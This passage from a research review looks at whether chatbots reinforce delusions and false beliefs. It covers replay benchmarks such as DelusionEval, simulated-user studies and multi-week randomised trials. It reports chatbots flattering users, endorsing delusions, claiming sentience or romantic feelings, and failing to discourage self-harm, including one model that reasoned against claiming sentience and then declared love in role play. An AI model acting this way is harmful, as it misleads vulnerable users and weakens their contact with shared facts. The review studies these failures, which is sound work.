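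Sharma and colleagues found that conversations were more likely to be rated moderate or severe when the user seemed more vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. The reason could again be that chatbots respond worse to vulnerable people, or that vulnerable people bring more unusual beliefs to them. Opus also judged vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so one judgement could have affected the other.

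Some psychiatrists take the objection seriously. John Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. He thinks press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. He also notes that even when a chatbot seems to have set off new symptoms, people have often stayed up all night and cut themselves off from others, which can bring on psychosis in someone with a genetic predisposition. An earlier review by Morrin of 20 press accounts, described in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, left open whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable.

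A chatbot can still harm someone who was already vulnerable. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis arises when stress acts on a predisposition, and treats the chatbot as a new source of stress. On this view, a person's condition and her chatbot use can affect each other. For example, someone who is sleeping badly might turn to the chatbot, which confirms a suspicion and keeps her awake longer. The chatbot could even partly cause the all-night use that Torous mentions as another explanation, if its replies encourage people to stay.

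The timing of cases is one way to separate the two directions of causation. The number of people on the verge of psychosis is unlikely to jump in a single month, but a company can change its chatbot overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI extended its chatbot's memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the reported onset of harm was concentrated between April and September of that year.

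Other events happened at the same time, however. Press reports about chatbot delusions began to appear that April, which gave people a name for what they had seen, and the Human Line Project started collecting accounts in August. Problems in the rated Claude conversations also rose around June, although OpenAI's update did not affect Claude. The hospital cases are ambiguous too. Of the 28 cases, 24 (86 per cent) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which covers about 57 per cent of the study period. But chatbot use also grew during that time, and clinicians became more likely to ask about it.

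Only 86 of the 185 accounts gave the month in which the harm began, and people often supplied it long afterwards. Companies have more exact records of which version each user had and when. If harm rose among users who received a more sycophantic version but not among similar users still waiting for it, early illness could not explain the difference.

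## Can simulated users reveal the problem before release?

OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic only after people were already using the update. Developers want to find such faults before release and without harming anyone, so they test chatbots without live users. Some tests replay messages that real people wrote. In others, a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a human, holds a new conversation with the chatbot.

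Both kinds of test measure the chatbot's behaviour, not anyone's beliefs. If researchers gave a new model Anna's conversations and her latest message, they could check whether it reminds her that she hasn't heard her friend's side, but not whether she would take the reminder seriously.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds a replay test from the Stanford-led chat logs described earlier. The researchers searched the logs for stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours. Eight team members checked the candidates and kept up to 50 for each behaviour. The final set has 589 different stretches from 18 people, and some stretches are used for more than one behaviour.

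| Group | Behaviours scored |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Praising the user, restating what the user said, calling the user's ideas momentous, dismissing counter-evidence, saying that others admire the user |
| Delusion | Endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities it lacks, bringing in metaphysical themes |
| Relationship | Expressing friendship, expressing romantic interest, claiming a unique connection |
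| Facilitating harm | Helping with self-harm, helping with violence |
| Discouraging harm | Discouraging self-harm, discouraging violence |

The model under test reads a stretch of the original transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A second model scores that reply, and the researchers then discard it. For the user's next message, the tested model reads the original transcript again, including the original chatbot's replies. A stretch of 20 messages therefore gives about ten separate tests rather than one new conversation.

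The judge, GPT-5.1, scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the researchers counted the behaviour as present if the score was above a set threshold. On messages that people had also labelled, GPT-5.1 matched the human majority 79.8 per cent of the time, and its agreement corrected for chance was 0.51. The paper's main text gives 0.57, but the appendix shows that this is roughly the figure for Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled the original logs. GPT-5.1 made enough errors that small differences between models mean little. Large differences are more credible, but GPT-5.1 may have favoured other OpenAI models. Human labels for each company's replies would show whether it did.

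The researchers tested 16 models. The table lists them by how often they endorsed a delusion.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
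| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing models from different companies, because the companies released them at different times. Within a company, newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, but the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. Having a model reason for longer before replying made little difference. In one case, Qwen3.5-397B generated reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient, then classified the conversation as creative role play and replied in character with a declaration of love.

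A model can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7 per cent of the relevant replies. The self-harm figures come from only six people's conversations.

### What the scores leave out

All 16 models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots, but this doesn't prove that chatbots have improved. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random. If researchers keep only those replies, its original score is 100 per cent, and the same chatbot scores 50 per cent when they run it again. Something like this happened with GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies. The original chatbots showed the four behaviours in the delusion group 86.2 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o did so 50.3 per cent of the time when the researchers reran it. The live product may also have had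 instructions and memories that the test lacked. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the rerun GPT-4o is fairer, and it still shows a large improvement of 34.7 percentage points for the same group.

Some of the 16 behaviours are harmless in context. When one user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them, and the judge gave the reply 10 out of 10 for praise, which counts towards sycophancy. Likewise, GPT-5.4's score of 15.6 per cent for the delusion group comes mostly from metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1 per cent of the relevant replies. The scores for individual behaviours are therefore more informative than the group averages.

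Short excerpts probably make chatbots look safer than they are. The excerpts average 18.6 messages, whereas conversations in the full logs average about 82. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to an excerpt, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Part of that rise may reflect a change in the sample, because only conversations with that many earlier messages could count towards the second figure. In a separate analysis that adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour, each extra 100 messages added about 4 points to the delusion score and 6 points to the relationship score, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

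The tested model also has to continue a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, so DelusionEval mainly tests recovery, one of the two abilities that Mehta and colleagues recommended testing. It provides less evidence about whether a model would have gone astray by itself. The replacement names that protect users' privacy sometimes look odd, so a model might also recognise that it is being tested.

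The conversations came from only 18 people, who each contributed between 3 and 99 stretches, so one unusual user could have a large influence on the results. But the main comparisons between models kept the same direction whichever person the researchers left out. Other teams can apply to use the conversations under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026). The released dataset has 725 entries and 18 behaviours, rather than the paper's 677 and 16, so new scores may not be directly comparable with the published ones.

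### When the user can answer back

A simulated user can respond to what the chatbot has just written, which lets researchers follow a whole conversation. In a replayed conversation, the user's messages are fixed, so if a new model gently questions a delusion, the next message still comes from someone whose chatbot agreed with them.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) used this method in an early test of what they call bidirectional belief amplification, in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In their simulation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each conversation opened with a worry much like Anna's, that colleagues had deliberately left the user out of a lunch. A third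 copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. After controlling for how paranoid each had already been, the coefficients were 0.37 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 0.45 for the user's influence on the chatbot. The researchers had given the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, so the result shows that two copies of the model can make each other more paranoid, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would start doing so. They accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. Mehta and colleagues later found a similar two-way pattern in real logs.

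In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real people. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from oneself. For comparison, they chose people from forums on subjects such as cooking and physics, and matched the two groups on writing style, topics and number of posts. They gave GPT-5-nano five of each person's posts and had it imitate that person for 34 turns of conversation with GPT-5 or one of two small open models.

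The researchers trained a classifier to tell posts in the first set of forums from other posts, and used it to follow each conversation. Its output, called DelusionScore, runs from 0 to 1. The table shows its average change per turn.

| Chatbot | Users from psychosis-related forums | Comparison users | Psychosis-related users, with the score given to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
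| LLaMA-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

Scores rose in the first group and fell slightly in the second. In the last column, the researchers told the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply, and scores fell instead of rising. The directions were the same in conversations of 20 and 50 turns, but the sizes of the changes are less certain. A straight line with GPT-5's average of 0.75 and rise of 0.021 per turn would pass the maximum score of 1 before the conversation ended. The paper's text also gives steeper falls for the comparison group than its table does.

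Both groups of users talked to a chatbot, so the gap between them does not show that the chatbot caused the rise. A language model told to imitate a frightened person might act more and more frightened with any partner. The last column is better evidence, because similar users' scores fell when only the chatbot's information changed. So something in the chatbot's ordinary replies seems to have contributed to the rise.

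It is less clear that the score measures delusion. People with depersonalisation usually know that their feeling of unreality is misleading, yet the classifier learned to treat their posts as delusion-related. The score could stay high while a user grows calmer if the conversation stays on the subject, and a chatbot could lower the score just by changing the subject. When the score was sorted into five levels, people who rated individual messages agreed with it 76 per cent of the time. Two raters also read 100 conversations and could usually tell which chatbots had received the score, because delusion-related language declined in those conversations. This supports the direction of the effect, but only for language.

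The sharpest rises came when simulated users questioned whether anything was real. The chatbots often replied with remarks like "it can be difficult to fully prove what is real". This is true and might interest a philosophy student, but a replay test or simulated user can show how a chatbot uses such a remark with someone who already doubts that their family exists.

### Testing the product people use

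Most automated tests reach a chatbot through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. People mostly use a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The language model Kimi K2 played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with openings about conspiracies, mania and homemade physics. For half of them, research assistants copied each message into the ChatGPT website by hand.

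GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. It was also 40 times as likely to refer the user to outside help on the website. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website than through the API, but the difference was smaller. GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour on the website was about three times GPT-5's, and testing through the API exaggerated that gap. When the researchers retested the same API connection two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A score therefore applies only to the chatbot version, access route and date tested.

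Unlike outsiders, developers can test the actual product before release, but their published results depend on what they count. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the company's published report on the model's tests), OpenAI describes tests for emotional reliance and mental health. A language model checks whether each reply breaks company policy, and the main measure, "not_unsafe", is based on the replies that don't. This method works for flagrant failures, but the replies Anna received would probably pass.

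Other published results compare a new model with an older one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performs much like earlier models on user wellbeing. Such comparisons can reassure users that a new model is no worse, but they don't give a failure rate. Sonnet 4.6, one of those earlier models, endorsed delusions in 15.2 per cent of the relevant DelusionEval replies, although those conversations were unusually difficult.

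OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same applies to tests for delusions, because the dangerous conversations may be longer and stranger than any the developer tried.

### Do simulated users change their minds like people?

Any test that tracks a simulated user's beliefs assumes that a language model revises them roughly as a person would. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point agreement scale. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language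 models then played each participant, using that person's age, education, personality and other details.

When the models were given a participant's real starting view, five of the six predicted final views with no significant bias towards agreement or disagreement. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points. When the models inferred the starting view from personal details, none of the six reproduced either the starting or the final views. Removing those details made no consistent difference when the models had the real starting view, so a long description of an invented person may add little realism.

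The models also took neutral positions too often, and their stated positions changed more often than people's did, but in smaller steps. Their rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to the participants'. In a long simulation, small errors could accumulate because each round starts from the last one's result, a risk Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift.

These participants read a few comments on ordinary subjects, so the results may not apply to someone absorbed in a long conversation with a chatbot. But they make it unsafe to assume that a simulated user is realistic. Shimgekar and colleagues checked that their simulated users wrote more like the people they imitated than like others in the same group, but a model can copy a person's style without revising its stated beliefs for the same reasons. Simulations often show steady escalation in small steps, which may partly reflect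 how language models revise beliefs.

Simulated users are still useful for finding failures, because the replies they prompt could also harm real users. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers from New York and London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis, and Grok told the user that "slipping is the point". One such reply is enough reason for a developer to look for the cause. Finding no harmful replies is weaker evidence that the model is safe if simulated users are more moderate than the people at risk.

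Simulated users can also help to compare models and check fixes, since both versions face the same users and some of the errors cancel out. But a simulated user who accepts the first correction will make two chatbots look identical if both question the user's suspicion at first and one gives in only at the third objection. Developers can reduce this problem by having several different models play the user, starting from beliefs that real people have expressed, and instructing some simulated users to persist. They should also judge a fix by a measure it doesn't rely on, so a chatbot that receives DelusionScore needs a different test.

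Simulated users cannot show how many people a chatbot will affect. Suppose 30 people in 100 change their view by two points after a conversation, and the other 70 don't change. A simulation in which 60 users in 100 each move by one point gives the same average change of 0.6 points. If harm begins at two points, the simulation predicts no harm even though 30 people are harmed.

Replay tests can't provide that number either, because it also depends on how many people bring such beliefs to a chatbot, how often they return and how they respond to its agreement. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 1.2 per cent of the relevant replies and GPT-4o in 36.7 per cent, but this does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 would harm thirty times fewer people. If each reply carried an independent 1.2 per cent risk of endorsing a delusion, a user who sent 60 such messages over three weeks would have about an even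 chance of receiving at least one endorsement.

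## What have studies lasting days or weeks found?

Tests with simulated users can show what a chatbot might tell Anna over three weeks, but finding out how it would affect her requires studies of real people. Six randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 followed people for between five days and four weeks. They mainly measured feelings about the chatbot, loneliness, well-being and willingness to take advice. They measured very few beliefs about the world, and most of those were about AI.

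### Five days of relationship advice

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial with 992 participants. Each participant talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set the daily topics, such as how to show appreciation or where to draw boundaries, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version kept nothing from earlier days. The memory version received summaries of the earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant had completed beforehand.

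The researchers asked whether personalisation makes people feel closer to a chatbot, rely on it too much, disclose more, become more comfortable asking it for advice, or regret what they shared. None of these questions was about factual beliefs. Sun and colleagues had found that a user's history can turn a chatbot's right answer into a wrong one, but this trial can't show whether people would believe such errors, because its conversations were about matters without right answers.

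The three groups did not differ detectably on most outcomes, but all three changed during the week. Closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points between the first conversation and the last. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but every participant had the same amount of exposure and there was no group without a chatbot. The topic also changed each day, so later conversations may have felt deeper because of their subject.

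After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much can put people off. But on the first day the memory version had no earlier conversation to draw on, so it differed from the control version only in its instructions. Those instructions probably explain why that group was less willing.

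The researchers came closest to testing belief after the last conversation when they asked participants to list up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip. They promised 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if the whole list was valid. Participants could open a box of 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, but the researchers had made half of them impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The researchers defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a participant included.

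Personalisation had no detectable effect on that number. The memory group included about 0.5 more of the possible suggestions than the control group, but this came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests. If the result holds up, it means people made more use of good suggestions, which is not a sign of worse discernment.

The task is a weak test of belief for other reasons. The answer key lists "replacement for compass needle" as impossible, but a magnetised paperclip does point north, so someone who knew this could score as over-reliant. All participants saw the same suggestions, which had nothing to do with the week's conversations. They did the task only once, so it can't show whether the five days made anyone more trusting.

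The result on advice from other people matters more for shared facts, since other people often correct us. Before and after the study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they would be asking various advisers about personal issues. After adjustment for their starting ratings, they ended up more comfortable with the chatbot than with friends (by 0.62 points), experts (0.66) or acquaintances (1.26). In the control and memory groups, comfort with asking people fell during the week. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts did not fall, and comfort with experts ended 0.30 points higher than in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a stored profile feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

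The trial can't rule out the possibility that five days of thinking about difficult relationships makes people warier of asking others, even without a chatbot. The question about chatbots also changed from giving ChatGPT and Gemini as examples beforehand to referring afterwards to the chatbot participants had just used for a week. Comfort ratings don't show whom participants went on to consult.

The memory group also seemed to tell the chatbot more about themselves. The number of personal statements in their messages rose faster than in the control group, most clearly for opinions and personal experiences. A sycophantic chatbot with a memory would therefore have more opinions to agree with. The researchers did not vary sycophancy, but they recommend that future studies test it together with personalisation.

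### Loneliness and attachment

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice). The four main outcomes were loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

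None of these is a belief about the world. Some participants spent the four weeks on subjects such as how historical events shaped modern technology, so a short quiz at the start and end could have shown whether they had become better informed or just more confident.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more. Across all groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues note that they cannot rule out causes such as holidays or the season, because every group used a chatbot.

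Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who had talked for the same length of time. But voice made people talk longer, for about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text, so someone who talked for six minutes was typical of the voice group but unusually talkative for the text group. Matching people on time therefore compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

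*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who used Replika, a companion chatbot, with people who used no chatbot. It assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

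With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed smaller effects, including ones as large as those in the sycophancy trial described below.

Participants who thought Replika had more of a mind reported that it affected their relationships more, usually for the better. Yet their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health were no better or worse than other people's. They may have noticed an effect that the questionnaire didn't detect, or people who feel warmly towards a chatbot may give it more credit.

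Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers created five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting varying amounts of a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or British policy.

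After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. But attachment to the relationship-seeking versions grew, which a single-session study would have missed. People felt sadder when conversations with these versions ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also finished with a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

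These averages hide differences between people. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Its memory made little difference to most outcomes, as in the DeepMind trial, although participants clearly noticed it.

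### A belief that did change

Kirk and colleagues did measure one belief about the world. At the end of the four weeks, participants rated whether AI systems really are conscious, are self-aware and feel emotions, pleasure and pain. Those who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had used the relationship-avoiding ones. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious.

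The researchers also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The difference in that trial was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change what people believe about AI in general. But the timing also differed, since one group answered at the end of a month of regular conversations and the other answered a month after its only conversation. The results would look the same if a single conversation shifted the belief immediately and the effect then faded. Researchers could test this by giving another group a single conversation just before the final questions.

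Nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, because whether AI could be conscious is still in dispute. The shift is still a concern, because the chatbot's manner is poor evidence on the question. The researchers adjusted its friendliness themselves, and all five versions ran on the same model. Even so, a chatbot that talks about its feelings may seem to be reporting them firsthand. The 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had all treated a chatbot as sentient, and this trial found a much weaker shift in the same direction among ordinary adults.

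Beliefs about crime or vaccines may not move in the same way. Participants formed their view of AI from a chatbot they used almost every day, but they also hear about crime from newspapers and neighbours. Those assigned to British policy discussed it for a month, but the main results do not cover whether they changed their minds about it.

Guingrich and Graziano asked Replika users three times whether the chatbot was conscious, could act for itself and had experiences. The other group answered the same questions about the word games and attributed some mental states to the games too. Scores on such questionnaires therefore partly reflect how people respond to odd questions.

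### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to Anna's situation. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

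Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from people close to them. On average, they preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so that result particularly needs repeating. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

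The results on certainty are more reassuring. Participants did not grow more certain of their views over the three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than those with the neutral one, though they were more certain than those whose chatbot challenged them. Ibrahim and colleagues also measured intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they could be wrong, before and after the trial. No outcome in these six trials comes closer to reality testing. On this measure, the sycophantic and neutral groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations. If the four groups were about equal in size, the data rule out a difference much larger than 0.15.

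That is evidence against a large average effect of flattery on how open-minded people think they are. It is weaker evidence about how they behave, because participants described themselves. The trial also gave beliefs little chance to build up, because the chatbot kept no memory between conversations and participants chose from a list of 16 topics instead of returning to one grievance. Anna became certain about one friend, and she could have done so without becoming surer of her opinions in general.

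The earlier experiments on personal conflicts could not show whether the sycophantic or the non-sycophantic chatbot had changed people's views. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. Part of the earlier difference may therefore have come from the non-sycophantic chatbots making people more self-critical. This is only a possibility, because the two teams used different measures.

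Agreement could also weaken reality testing without making anyone more certain, by giving other people fewer chances to object. In another experiment by the team, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally ask. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked about the situation enough. They also expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. If Anna felt this way, she might see her brother as often as before but never mention her friend. She would then not hear his suggestion about the new job, and a measure of time spent with family would show no change.

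### Acting on advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people do what a chatbot suggests. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people, who each had one 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. The study therefore had a long follow-up but only a brief exposure to the chatbot.

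According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, 75 per cent of participants told researchers two weeks later that they had followed the advice. The figure was still 60 per cent for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice did not generally improve people's well-being.

These figures are self-reported and do not measure how many people the chatbot persuaded. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would count as having followed the advice if the chatbot recommended it.

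People can also follow advice without believing it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that coffee is ruining his sleep. He doubts it but gives up coffee for two weeks, sleeps no better and goes back to drinking it. He has used the advice to test the claim behind it, which is good reality testing. Another man gives up coffee, sleeps no better and decides that he must need longer without it. Both would say "yes" if asked whether they had followed the advice. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask each man how sure he was that coffee was the cause, both before he gave it up and afterwards.

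### Beliefs that nobody tracked

A limited search of research preprints found no trial or panel study that repeatedly measured factual beliefs among people using a chatbot over days or weeks. One may exist elsewhere, for example in a medical journal. Follow-ups to the conspiracy experiments measured people's beliefs again after two months, but each participant had had only one conversation.

Other recent studies that follow people over time also focus on well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a panel study with 439 people at follow-up, links continued use of chatbots for companionship to lower well-being and less contact with people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that the support app Flourish helped students' positive moods but had no detectable effect on their negative ones.

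Mitchell and colleagues list changes in opinions and beliefs as a separate category of long-term risk, alongside emotional, cognitive and clinical risks. They point out that persuasion spread over many conversations is harder to detect than persuasion within one. But the controlled trials they describe measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence.

| Trial | Length | People | Main outcomes | Beliefs about the world |
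|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days, daily conversations | 992 | Closeness, over-reliance, disclosure, comfort asking for advice, regret | Possible uses of a paperclip, tested once |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, daily conversations | 981 | Loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence, compulsive use | None among the main outcomes |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks, daily conversations | 183 | Loneliness, social health, felt effect on relationships | Whether the chatbot has a mind |
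| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, conversations every weekday | 2,028 | Appeal, attachment, emotional and social health | Whether AI is conscious |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | 1,364 | Preferred adviser, feeling understood, humility, view of oneself | None among the main outcomes, though certainty about personal dilemmas was a further measure |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1 conversation, follow-up after 2 weeks | 2,302 | Following advice, well-being | None among the main outcomes |

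Large randomized trials show that a chatbot's manner can affect how attached people become to it within a month, and that sycophancy can make people somewhat readier to take their problems to a chatbot. The evidence on lasting changes to factual beliefs is limited to a small shift in beliefs about AI consciousness and no detectable change in humility. Neither finding shows whether users still accept the same facts as other people, and the main results don't include any comparison of participants' factual beliefs with one another.

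The lack of a finding is therefore not evidence that beliefs stayed the same. If Anna had taken part in one of these trials, she might have reported feeling close to the chatbot, less lonely and well understood. Her certainty about her friend could have risen from 50 to 95 per cent without changing any of those answers.

The trials also involved much less chatbot use than the cases that have worried clinicians. Participants in the four-week trials had about 20 to 30 conversations each, while the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed had about 250 on average, all by choice. Even if a month of short daily conversations left factual beliefs unchanged, we could conclude little about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours each day.

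Chatbot users might also have become better informed during these trials, as people did in the British experiments on political knowledge. The trials would not have recorded that improvement either, even if it lasted for weeks.

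## What study could detect a slow change?

To detect a slow loss of contact with shared facts, researchers would have to compare different advisers over months, ask users questions with known answers throughout, and keep asking after users stop using their adviser.

One such study would recruit adults who already ask chatbots for personal advice, because they have real habits to observe and would not be taking on a new risk. Each would nominate a friend or relative willing to answer a few questions. The study would last 22 weeks, with two weeks of baseline measurements, twelve weeks with an assigned adviser, and eight weeks after the adviser is withdrawn. The longest trials described earlier lasted four weeks.

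### Four groups

Researchers would assign participants by chance to an ordinary chatbot, a less sycophantic version of it, web search, or no adviser.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary and less sycophantic chatbot | Does the chatbot's tendency to agree change beliefs? |
| Ordinary chatbot and web search | Does it matter whether people ask a chatbot or look things up? |
| Ordinary chatbot and no adviser | What does the chatbot add to the rest of a person's life? |
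| Less sycophantic chatbot and no adviser | Does any harm remain once developers reduce the sycophancy? |
| Web search and no adviser | Does time spent researching a subject change beliefs by itself? |

The first comparison matters most, because a company could act on the result. Both versions should run on the same model, search the same sources and be equally friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot by having GPT-4o write a reply, then using a second request to remove validating language. That deals with flattery, but the remaining facts could still favour the user. Before the trial, researchers should give both versions questions with a known pool of facts and record which facts each one reports.

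Two versions may not be enough, so a third, intermediate version would be worth adding if there is money for it. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm chatbots were more engaging and created more attachment than very cold or very warm ones. If sycophancy works similarly, crude flattery might put people off while a milder form persuades them.

The web search group would need results without AI-written summaries, because reading those would amount to using another chatbot. Researchers would also ask the two groups not assigned a chatbot to stop using chatbots, which many people would find hard.

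### Requiring use or encouraging it

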